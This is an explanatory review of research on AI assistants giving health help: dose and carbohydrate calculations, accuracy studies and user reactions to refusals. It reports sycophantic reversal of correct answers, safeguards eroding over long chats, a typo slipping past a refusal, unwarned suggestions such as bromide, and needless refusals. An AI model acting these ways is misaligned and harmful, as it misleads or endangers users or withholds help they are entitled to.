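An assistant calculates a child's dose of liquid medicine from the weight the parent gives, the strength on the label, and a dose per kilogram from the label or the model's knowledge. A mistake in any of these makes the answer wrong. If the parent gives the weight in pounds and the model treats it as kilograms, the volume is 2.2 times what it should be. If the bottle is half as strong as the model assumes, the child gets half the intended dose. An assistant that repeats the weight and strength with their units gives the parent a chance to notice a mistake. If the packet has a table of doses by weight, reading the table is safer than calculating the dose.

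### How grams become units of insulin

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they have to take it with meals. Many work out the dose by estimating the carbohydrate in the food and dividing by a personal ratio:

units of insulin = grams of carbohydrate ÷ grams covered by one unit

Someone who takes 1 unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate needs 6 units for a 60 g meal. If an assistant estimates 80 g from a photo of that meal, they take 8. If each unit lowers their blood glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, the two extra units bring it 5 mmol/L lower than intended, say to 3 instead of 8, which is below the usual lower limit of 3.9. Low blood glucose can cause confusion, seizures and loss of consciousness. An estimate that is too low leaves glucose too high, which usually causes harm more slowly.

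In *Comparative accuracy of automated carbohydrate estimation using NutriDish and ChatGPT-5*, Lian, Lian and colleagues (2026) explain that carbohydrate errors of up to 10 g generally make little difference, while errors of about 20 g can matter. They photographed 150 foods in Singapore and had a dietitian calculate the carbohydrate from weighed portions. ChatGPT-5 was off by 8.7 g on average and came within 10 g for 69.3% of the foods. NutriDish, an app built to estimate carbohydrate, was off by 5.9 g and came within 10 g for 80.7%. They left out soups, drinks and dishes mixed with sauces, and many of the foods were single items such as fruit or plain rice, so errors on a full dinner would probably be larger.

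The model's knowledge of food seems good. Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting*, described 124 meals in words, with the weight of each ingredient. ChatGPT-5's carbohydrate estimates were off by only 2.7 g on average and were within 10 g for 98.4% of the meals. The two studies used different foods, but the gap suggests that most of the error with photos comes from judging what is on the plate and how much of it there is, which is the same problem as judging the width of an alcove.

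Patients are not accurate either. At the start of a Swiss trial, 44 adults took a quiz with 16 pictures of meals (Piazza, Laesser and colleagues, 2025, *App-based automated meal analysis in adults with type 1 diabetes*). Their typical error was 22.8 g of carbohydrate, or 44%, although they had lived with diabetes for about 22 years on average. The next table converts these errors into insulin for people with three different ratios.

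| Error in carbohydrate | 8 g per unit | 10 g per unit | 15 g per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 g (ChatGPT-5, from weights) | 0.3 units | 0.3 units | 0.2 units |
| 8.7 g (ChatGPT-5, from photos) | 1.1 units | 0.9 units | 0.6 units |
| 20 g (large enough to matter) | 2.5 units | 2.0 units | 1.3 units |
| 22.8 g (patients, from pictures) | 2.9 units | 2.3 units | 1.5 units |

The patients' pictures included meals with up to 140 g of carbohydrate, and larger meals allow larger errors, so the last row is weaker evidence for using ChatGPT than it seems.

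### Newer models and whole days of meals

*Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error* (Li, 2026) tested eight models in October 2026 on photos of 802 meals from an Australian feeding trial, in which staff weighed everything before and after each meal. The table shows how far four of the models were from the true carbohydrate total for a whole day. On about 95% of days, the error should fall within the range in the last column.

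| Model | Average error | Range for single days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +1% | −40% to +43% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +11% | −25% to +47% |
| GPT-6 Astra | +21% | −23% to +64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +25% | −24% to +75% |

For someone who eats 200 g of carbohydrate a day and needs 20 units of insulin to cover it, following Opus 5.5 would mean taking 5 units too many on an average day and 15 too many at the top of its range. Following Haiku 5.5 would give nearly the right dose on average, but on a single day the dose could be 8 units short or almost 9 over, so the average is a poor guide to whether a particular dose is safe.

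Six of the other seven models also overestimated carbohydrate, by 11% or more, which is the kind of error that leads to too much insulin. Li studied energy more closely and found that all eight models' estimates were too close to a typical day's intake, so they were too high on days of light eating and too low on days of heavy eating. If carbohydrate follows the same pattern, people with small appetites are most at risk of an insulin overdose.

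The models had an advantage because they saw each tray both before and after the meal. Someone who injects before eating has only the first photo and has to guess how much they will leave. On a sample of 100 meals, a higher reasoning setting improved energy estimates by more than one percentage point for only the smallest model.

### One photo, five hundred answers

An app normally shows one estimate, so the user can't see how much the model's answer would change if they asked again. For Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times*, a diabetes blogger sent 13 meal photos to four models, about 500 times each, with a prompt adapted from an open-source insulin delivery system. The next table gives the gap between the highest and lowest estimates for the same photo, converted to insulin at 10 g of carbohydrate per unit.

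| Model | Gap for a typical photo | Gap for the worst photo |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 units | 13.6 units |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.3 units | 16.6 units |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 units | 16.2 units |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.7 units | 42.9 units |

The largest gap came from a photo of paella, which Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated at anywhere from 55 g to 484 g. Each gap is between the lowest and highest of 500 answers, so most users would see an answer nearer the middle. The newer models in Li's study were more consistent, and two estimates for the same meal differed on average by 6% to 12% of its energy.

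As with distances, a consistent answer can still be wrong. According to the bread's packet, a cheese sandwich had 40 g of carbohydrate. Claude answered about 28 g almost every time, which would leave the person 1.2 units of insulin short. GPT-5.4 averaged 74 g, which would mean 3.4 units too many. Averaging several answers reduces random error, but it would not correct Claude's consistent 12 g underestimate. If single answers typically vary by 11%, the average of four varies by about 5.5%, because the spread shrinks with the square root of the number of answers.

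A new photo can change the answer more than a new try. Wang, Lane and Waki (2026), in *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, took pairs of photos of 20 meals, changing the camera angle or the arrangement of the dishes, and asked GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 about each photo 60 times. They separated the two sources of disagreement with the formula

average squared difference = (difference between the two photos' average answers)² + spread of photo A² + spread of photo B²

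If one angle gives 50 g on average and the other 60 g, and answers to each typically vary by 4 g, the typical difference between two answers, one from each angle, is √(10² + 4² + 4²), or about 11.5 g. Nearly all of that comes from the angle. GPT-5.1's answers varied more overall than those of the older GPT-4o, mainly because changes in the photo affected them more. Wang and colleagues suggest combining several photos, which would reduce this uncertainty and show the user some of it.

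Diabettech's prompt asked four models for a confidence score with every item of food, and in all four the scores had almost no relation to accuracy. Claude's average error was 17.3 g when its confidence was above 0.85 and 9.1 g when it was lower. Thirteen photos are too few to settle the matter, and only five had really reliable reference values. Still, the results give developers no reason to expect that hiding low-confidence estimates would make the remaining ones safer.

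Some readers objected that the test left out details a sensible user would give, such as the brand of the food. The results of Zagaroli and colleagues support this objection, because ChatGPT-5 rarely made large errors when the prompt included the food's weight. The assistant can ask for such details. For the sandwich, a photo of the bread packet would have let it use the label instead of estimating.

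### An estimate of the food or an order for the dose

Diabettech's *In Conversation with…. Carb Counting with AI* asked chatbots for an insulin dose based on a photo of a meal. ChatGPT recommended 3 to 3.5 units, Copilot 2.2 to 3.3, Perplexity 1.4 to 1.7 and Grok 1.1 to 1.7, all four with a strong disclaimer. Claude refused to give a dose because it couldn't determine the amount of carbohydrate accurately and because the decision belonged to the user and their healthcare team.

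The highest of these doses is about three times the lowest, and the disclaimers did not narrow the gap. Claude's refusal to state a dose was reasonable, but refusing to discuss the carbohydrate would not have been, because the person still has to eat and will enter some number into the pump. DTN-UK, a British network of diabetes technology specialists, takes a similar position. It accepts that general chatbots may help with a first estimate of carbohydrate, but warns that they often misjudge food and can't safely recommend insulin doses.

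The Swiss trial suggests that a rough estimate can be useful. It tested SNAQ, an app that measures food with an iPhone's lidar sensor and looks up its contents in a database. In an earlier test with canteen meals, the app's average error was 44.3%, compared with 71.0% for people with diabetes judging the same meals. In the trial, half of the 44 adults used the app and the other half carried on as usual. After three weeks, the share of time that glucose stayed in the target range was 6.6 percentage points higher with the app, or about an hour and a half a day. Time below the range did not differ significantly.

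Several things made those errors less dangerous. All the participants had insulin pumps that adjust automatically to glucose readings, they could correct the app's figure, and they used the app for fewer than half of their meals. Someone who injects insulin by hand and accepts a chatbot's number has none of these protections. The gain also disappeared when participants stopped using the app.

A good reply would name each food and its estimated portion, give the total as a range, and ask for a packet or a weight if the range is wide. The user can then apply their own ratio. If the range is 45 to 75 g and the ratio is 10 g per unit, the uncertainty is 3 units. The assistant should point out that the photo can't settle a difference that large.

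### When the answer came too easily

In August 2025, doctors in Seattle published the case of a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with a bromide salt for three months. Bromide builds up in the body and affects the brain. He became paranoid, began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation, but when they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer also included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

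Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, but this use was dangerous. Asking what the substitute was for might have prevented the harm.

In January 2026, the Californian news site SFGate reported that a 19-year-old had died of an overdose after asking ChatGPT about recreational drugs over about 18 months. ChatGPT refused at first and told him to seek professional help, but it gave him advice in later conversations. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable over long exchanges.

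These cases can't show how often such harm happens or prove that the chatbot was the only cause, but they do suggest where caution is needed. A stricter rule against quoting packet limits would have helped neither man. The chatbot needed to ask the first man about his purpose. The early refusals protected the second man only until the chatbot stopped refusing, so developers have to test whole conversations as well as opening questions.

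Errors in reading medicines can do harm that is harder to notice. In *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation*, an early report on the 2024 diary study, Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that participants trusted the app enough to use it to identify medicines and get advice about doses.

### When the answer never came

Harm from too much caution is harder to document, because doctors don't write case reports when an app declines to read a label. The evidence is in missing answers and needless referrals. For example, the app in the diary study declined to read some text, and chatbots advised people to see a professional about minor symptoms. The models in *RxScribe Bench* also left legible entries blank.

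Leaving out a medicine can be as dangerous as getting one wrong. If the assistant reads out two of the three medicines on a prescription, the user may never learn about the third. Leaving something out is safe only when the user can tell that it's missing, so the assistant should say that there is a third line it can't read.

The harm in refusing to estimate carbohydrate depends on how wrong the person's own estimate would be. In the Swiss trial, 45% of participants found estimating a significant burden, and 16% avoided some meals because they couldn't judge the carbohydrate. If an assistant's figure is typically 9 g off and the person's own guess is typically 23 g off, withholding the figure makes the dose less accurate. Those two errors were measured on different meals, so the real difference could be much smaller.

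### How the professionals compare

Dietitians are better than most people at estimating food, though perhaps not by much. In a poster from Carbsnap, which sells a carbohydrate-counting app, GPT-4o came closer to the true amount than dietitians 54% of the time, although the dietitians had the lower median error. It came closer than other people 70% of the time. A company's own poster is weak evidence, but these results are not entirely favorable to its product.

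The Australian feeding trial allows a rough comparison of energy estimates by trained analysts and AI models. Analysts working from participants' food photos were right on average, and their daily estimates typically varied by 15%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's daily errors ran from −28% to +27%, a typical variation of about 14% (55 ÷ 3.92). Li warns against using these figures to decide which is better, because the analysts and the model assessed different days and possibly different people. Seven of the eight models had wider errors than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

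Even the professionals' reference answers contain mistakes. When Zagaroli and colleagues reviewed ChatGPT's errors, a third of their notes were about discrepancies with the reference values, which two diabetes doctors and a nutritionist had agreed on.

The best-known comparison for health questions in general is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. Doctors wrote criteria for grading replies to 5,000 realistic health conversations, including whether a reply asks for missing facts, admits uncertainty and sends people to emergency care only when they need it. Doctors who wrote replies without AI scored lower than the leading models, partly because the grading rewards thoroughness and doctors don't usually write long replies to strangers. When doctors could edit the models' replies, they improved those from 2024 models but not those from April 2025 models.

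HealthBench doesn't separate questions about doses from other questions, and its doctors saw only the conversation, as the models did. It therefore can't show how a chatbot compares with a pharmacist who can see the patient's record.

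## How users respond to refusals, caveats and confident answers

The effect of a reply depends on how users react to it as well as on its accuracy, because they may catch a wrong answer before it does much harm or ignore a right one. Users notice a refusal at once but may never find out that a confident answer was wrong, so their opinions of refusals and errors are hard to compare.

### Two weeks with one app

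The diary study of 20 blind and low-vision people recorded refusals and errors in daily life. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues built an app that used GPT-4o to describe each photo in a sentence and take questions about it. They added no restrictions of their own, so the refusals came from OpenAI's model. Participants made 551 diary entries and asked 626 questions, of which the researchers judged 549 answerable.

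The app's opening descriptions were very accurate, and 91.8% contained no hallucination. It did much worse on the answerable questions, getting 56.6% fully correct, and 22.2% of its replies contained something false. The next table separates requests to read text or graphics from all other questions. Its top row includes answers that left something out but contained no errors.

| Reply | Reading text (156 questions) | Everything else (393) | All (549) |
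|---|---|---|---|
| Fully or partly right, nothing false | 41.0% | 71.8% | 63.0% |
| Contained something false | 34.6% | 17.3% | 22.2% |
| Abstained | 17.9% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Ignored the question or failed to respond | 6.4% | 3.1% | 4.0% |

The 34.6% is a share of all requests to read text, including those the app didn't answer. Of its 118 answers, 54 (46%) contained an error. The errors included wrong cooking times, addresses and medicine doses, which are easy to miss because they sound as plausible as the right ones.

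Abstaining on those photos would have prevented the errors. But the app was mostly cautious about sensitive text rather than unreadable text, so it needed to change which photos it abstained on, not just abstain more often.

### Refusals that users could not predict

Of the 59 abstentions, 28 were refusals to read text and 15 came when participants wanted the app to identify people or objects. Privacy probably explains most of these 43, although the researchers did not count the reasons.

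The app was as inconsistent about describing people as it was about reading letters. It refused several times to tell one woman about gender or eye colour, while two other participants could get descriptions of their own appearance. One participant got past the block by accident when he meant to ask the app to describe a man but typed "Discord a man there".

Whether a model answers can also depend on the language of the question. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model read out a book's title when asked in English. When asked the same question in Greek, it replied that the question could not be answered.

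Users who get refusals like these can't tell whether to retake the photo, reword the request or try another app. If the refusals were consistent, users could at least learn which questions to take elsewhere.

### Few refusals about sizes or medicines

The diary study provides very little evidence about refusals to measure or to advise on a dose, because it grouped size with colour, shape and other visible qualities and did not count medicines separately. Only 16 of the 549 replies were abstentions on tasks other than reading text and identifying things, so refusals to give a size made up at most 2.9% of replies. The true share is probably lower, because the 16 also cover requests for descriptions, locations and advice.

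These figures may leave out some refusals. If someone asked for the width of an alcove in a photo with nothing of known size, the researchers may have judged the question unanswerable, which would have excluded it. Refusals to read a medicine label would be among the 28 about text, but the paper doesn't separate them from refusals to read letters.

An early analysis of 60 entries includes one question about a dose, from a 72-year-old blind woman: "What amount of [Tylenol] medication should I take?" Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues do not quote the reply, but they report that the app answered all nine of her questions. They had asked participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone, so her question doesn't show that she would have acted on the answer.

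### Why trust stayed high

On average, participants rated their trust in the app at 3.76 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 4.13. Of the 446 completed entries, 26 (about 6%) had one of the two lowest trust ratings. Each rating covered the whole exchange, so an excellent description could make up for a wrong answer that followed it.

People evidently noticed that the newer app's descriptions were better. In the same team's earlier diary study, which used an older captioning model, descriptions were much less accurate, and trust averaged 2.43 on a four-point scale, compared with the equivalent of 3.07 for the newer app. One participant gradually stopped checking the newer app's answers after it had been right many times. That would be reasonable if the app were equally good at everything, but describing a kitchen well is little evidence that it can read a dose.

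Most low ratings came when participants found out about a mistake. One man gave the lowest satisfaction score after the app misread an aeroplane seat number and caused confusion during boarding. Another participant asked whether some cheese had blue mould on it, and the app replied that none was visible, but a friend standing nearby could see the mould. If the participant had been alone, the entry might have received a good rating.

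Length can also make an answer more convincing. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an experiment in which blind and low-vision people tended to find long answers plausible whether or not they were correct.

For these reasons, user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether declining to answer helped. Suppose two people photograph the same blurred medicine label. The app tells one that it can't read the dose, and she rates it 2 out of 5. It tells the other the wrong dose, and he rates it 5. A developer who compared the ratings would conclude that the app should guess.

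Ratings are better at detecting needless refusals. Participants were dissatisfied with text reading more often than with other uses, partly because the app refused unpredictably, which was a real fault. The ratings may not apply to beginners, since everyone in the study already used such apps.

### When the assistant cannot help a blind user

Some replies identify a problem without giving the user a way to solve it. A blind woman told Xie and colleagues that Be My AI had called her picture blurry and asked her to put the label in the frame, which she didn't know how to do. Eight of the 14 people they interviewed turned to human helpers when they had trouble aiming the camera. One of them recalled a helper who noticed that her lights were off and told her to turn them on. She expected an AI would just have said "dark room".

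Another complaint was that Be My AI would report stairs ahead without giving the distance. One woman asked, "How far are they? Are they going up?", though she also pointed out that a cane or guide dog could tell her. Leaving out the distance is an inconvenience to someone with a cane, but a wrong distance could be dangerous if she trusted it over the cane.

ChatGPT's live video feature often asked blind people to look for themselves. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, eight blind or low-vision people used it to examine objects and find their way around unfamiliar places. When a blind woman wanted the ingredients on two seasoning bottles, ChatGPT eventually asked, "Are you able to read them off the label?" Several participants told ChatGPT they were blind, but it mostly failed to adapt.

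The assistant told another woman that she might have to check a sign or "ask someone nearby". She told the researchers that a blind person might feel dismissed by this, and that people are often afraid to reveal that they cannot see. So being referred to a passer-by can be socially uncomfortable even when one is available and willing to help. Naming a service that the user has already chosen, such as a video call to a volunteer, avoids much of that discomfort.

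Xie and colleagues propose that Be My AI pass questions about someone's age or gender to a human helper instead of declining to answer them. The user would then get an answer without starting again. The same approach could work for a label that the assistant can't read. It would suit medicines that users want to keep private less well, unless users could choose whether a stranger saw the photo.

Assistants sometimes failed at a task without refusing it. One man asked ChatGPT to tell him when it could read the label on a spice bottle he was turning in his hand. It agreed and then stayed silent. After turning the bottle all the way round, he had to infer that it probably couldn't read the label.

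In other cases ChatGPT answered from general knowledge. When a woman asked about the calories in some juice cartons, it said they typically contained 150 to 170 per serving, but the cartons in the test contained 35 or 100. This is like quoting the general limit for acetaminophen instead of the one on the packet. Such a figure sounds as if it came from the label, so the user has no reason to ask for another photo.

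Users could also make ChatGPT abandon a correct answer by questioning it. A woman held up two spray bottles, and it correctly told her that both were ruby grapefruit. When she asked whether it was sure they weren't peppermint citrus, it changed its answer. She then asked what the label said, and it insisted on peppermint citrus. A blind person who asks "Are you sure this isn't my ibuprofen?" could cause the same error. Asking a neutral question, such as "What is this medicine?", in a new conversation would be a better check.

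After experiences like these, one man said he would prefer "no information at all" to misleading information. Karamolegkou and colleagues surveyed 106 people with visual impairments and also found that inaccuracy was a major problem, partly because users struggled to check what the AI told them. Even so, 87% used AI for visual assistance or would consider it. The 9% who declined cited accuracy, reliability and the lack of a personal touch.

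### People may prefer a wrong answer to a refusal

An experiment with a wider group found that people's ratings did not match that preference. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people to judge replies in 18 exchanges with an AI system. The system refused never, occasionally or often, and it gave its refusals with or without an explanation. The questions covered everyday subjects such as health, law and finance. Some answers were true and others were deliberately false.

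Participants were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals. They rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, so they had some sense that these answers were wrong but still preferred them to refusals. In the diary study, by contrast, people may have rated wrong answers highly because they didn't notice the errors.

The participants had not chosen the questions, however, and nothing they did depended on the answers. Someone who needs to know a dose may care much more about accuracy, as the blind man who preferred no information evidently did. The experiment is better evidence of how people rate AI systems in general than of what they would want when taking medicine. It still matters for training, because raters with the same preference would teach a model to guess.

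The experiment also tested whether declining some questions makes users trust an assistant's other answers more, since they might conclude that it answers only when it has good grounds. Participants rated the answers of systems that refused as no more accurate than those of the system that never refused. Selective answering can still protect people by withholding wrong answers.

Participants with a high need for cognitive closure, meaning a strong dislike of uncertainty, gave lower ratings to systems that refused. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so they had the most to gain from well-judged refusals.

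False answers can also change what people believe. Nahar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with an AI-generated persona that invented answers to 52% of the questions it lacked the information to answer. Participants accepted the invented answer in more than half of those cases.

### Explained refusals and partial answers

People react differently to different forms of refusal. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), by Zheng and colleagues, compared five kinds of reply, from a flat refusal to a full answer. The examples below illustrate each kind with a reply to someone who asks how many Tylenol Extra Strength caplets they can take.

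| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't help with that." |
| Explained refusal | "I can't give a dose, because the safe amount depends on your health." |
| Redirection | "A pharmacist can help you with that." |
| Partial answer | "Acetaminophen relieves pain. Adults should space out their doses and keep to a daily limit." |
| Full answer | "The label allows adults two caplets every six hours, and no more than six in 24 hours." |

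According to Nahar and colleagues' summary, people reacted better to explained refusals than to direct ones but preferred a full answer to either. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) adds that people viewed a direct refusal more negatively than a reply that gave safe general information and left out harmful details. It cites similar findings from 2024 by Wester and colleagues, whose participants found brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than ones that gave information or pointed them elsewhere.

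A partial answer works well when only part of a question is dangerous, because the assistant can help with the rest, but it works much less well for a medicine label. *Let Them Down Easy!* describes partial answers as creating "an illusion of compliance", since they contain no phrase such as "I'm sorry, I cannot". A blind person who hears the partial answer in the table might conclude that the packet gives no dose. If an assistant leaves out the dose, it should tell the user that the label states one and where else to find it.

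In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, explanations made people more satisfied with refusals only when refusals were rare. Even then, average satisfaction over the whole session was slightly lower than with the system that never refused. A polite reason therefore probably won't make up for an assistant declining every question about size.

The only reasons given in those explanations were missing or conflicting information, and none included a next step for the user. A reply with a next step might work better, such as "I can't judge the width because nothing in the photo shows the scale, so please hold a bank card against the wall." The experiment did not test such replies.

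### What a caveat changes

In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested medical answers that included first-person expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...". Nahar and colleagues report that these expressions reduced people's confidence in the model and their reliance on it. Lower reliance helps people when the answer is wrong but harms them when it is right, so caveats are most useful when they appear mainly on wrong answers.

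In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested detailed warnings about AI on 500 people. One group saw only a standard disclaimer. The other four read a series of cards about the risks of AI. The cards were either general or specific to health, and either did or did not explain how language models come to make errors. All five groups then saw the same sample conversations about health.

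The cards reduced trust in AI for health information by 0.45 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 67% of the people who saw only the disclaimer trusted AI more than the average person who read the cards. Cards about health lowered trust more than general cards did.

But the cards did not make people more confident overall about when to rely on AI. Those who knew more about AI became more confident than similar people who saw only the disclaimer. Those who knew less lost more trust without becoming more confident. People who least enjoyed analytical thinking became less confident. The experiment measured attitudes, so it can't show whether anyone would have made a better decision.

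Caveats should depend on the quality of the photo, because users who become wary of every answer ignore good information along with bad. As an invented example, suppose an assistant reads 100 labels and gets 80 right. A user who ignores a quarter of the readings at random loses about 20 right ones and avoids about 5 wrong ones. If the assistant adds a caveat only to the 25 readings from blurred photos, 15 of which are wrong, a user who ignores those loses 10 right readings and avoids 15 wrong ones.

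Users also need to understand how an assistant arrived at its stated confidence. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people received AI answers to medical questions, some with information about how certain the model was. Several complained that they couldn't tell how the system worked out its certainty, which made it hard to act on. Others simply trusted the AI. A reason such as "glare hides the second digit" avoids this problem because the user understands it and can take another photo.

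Many participants checked the answers whether or not they saw information about uncertainty. The researchers suggest that the medical subject, widespread awareness of AI errors and the prominent search tools may all have encouraged checking. If the tools did contribute, making answers easy to check, as Aira Verify does for blind users, could be as useful as a well-worded caveat.

*What's the Difference?* (2026) tested how spoken advice from an AI affected people trying to diagnose an illness. The advice drove their decisions whether it was right or wrong, with no detectable difference between human-sounding and mechanical voices. The paper recommends matching the AI's stated confidence to its reliability and prompting users to consider why their first guess might be wrong. It particularly emphasizes reminding them to seek professional care before the AI confirms that guess, so a caveat at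 the end of the reply would come too late.

### Whether people see a professional afterwards

Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* reports that about 42% of the Americans who used AI for advice on physical health never followed up with a doctor or other professional. The figure comes from a KFF poll of 1,343 adults in February and March 2026. About 390 of them (29%) had used AI for physical health in the past year, so the 42% could easily be off by five percentage points.

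The poll didn't establish what the AI had told people, so the figure doesn't show that they ignored a referral. Most of them probably received one, given how often the models Reis and colleagues tested recommended a professional. But those models did so even for minor symptoms, so some people who stayed at home may have chosen sensibly.

Some people also hope AI can help them decide whether to stay at home without professional advice. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* reports that 41% of the people in KFF's poll who used AI said a major reason was wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. PBS describes an assistant school principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and asks ChatGPT or Copilot whether she needs an appointment for a problem or can keep an eye on it herself. An AI assistant that recommends a doctor almost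 every time gives her little help with that decision. An answer such as "See someone today if the fever passes 39°C, otherwise wait two days" would be much more useful to her.

AI doesn't seem to have replaced doctors for most people. PBS reports that about eight in ten American adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year, and about three in ten had used AI. But these figures describe the whole population, and someone can see a doctor about one problem and rely on a chatbot for another.

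In the same KFF poll, 19% of the people who used AI for health information cited the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% cited not having a regular provider. Advice to see a doctor won't remove either obstacle, but suggesting a free call to a pharmacist or poison centre might help users avoid both.

KFF's 42% can't be used to estimate how many people would reach nobody if the assistant declined to answer. The people polled had used AI for advice, which may have made a doctor seem unnecessary. People who got no answer might try harder to find someone, or they might guess. A trial could measure this by randomly giving users either a referral alone or an answer with a referral, then asking them the next day whom they had contacted and what they had taken.
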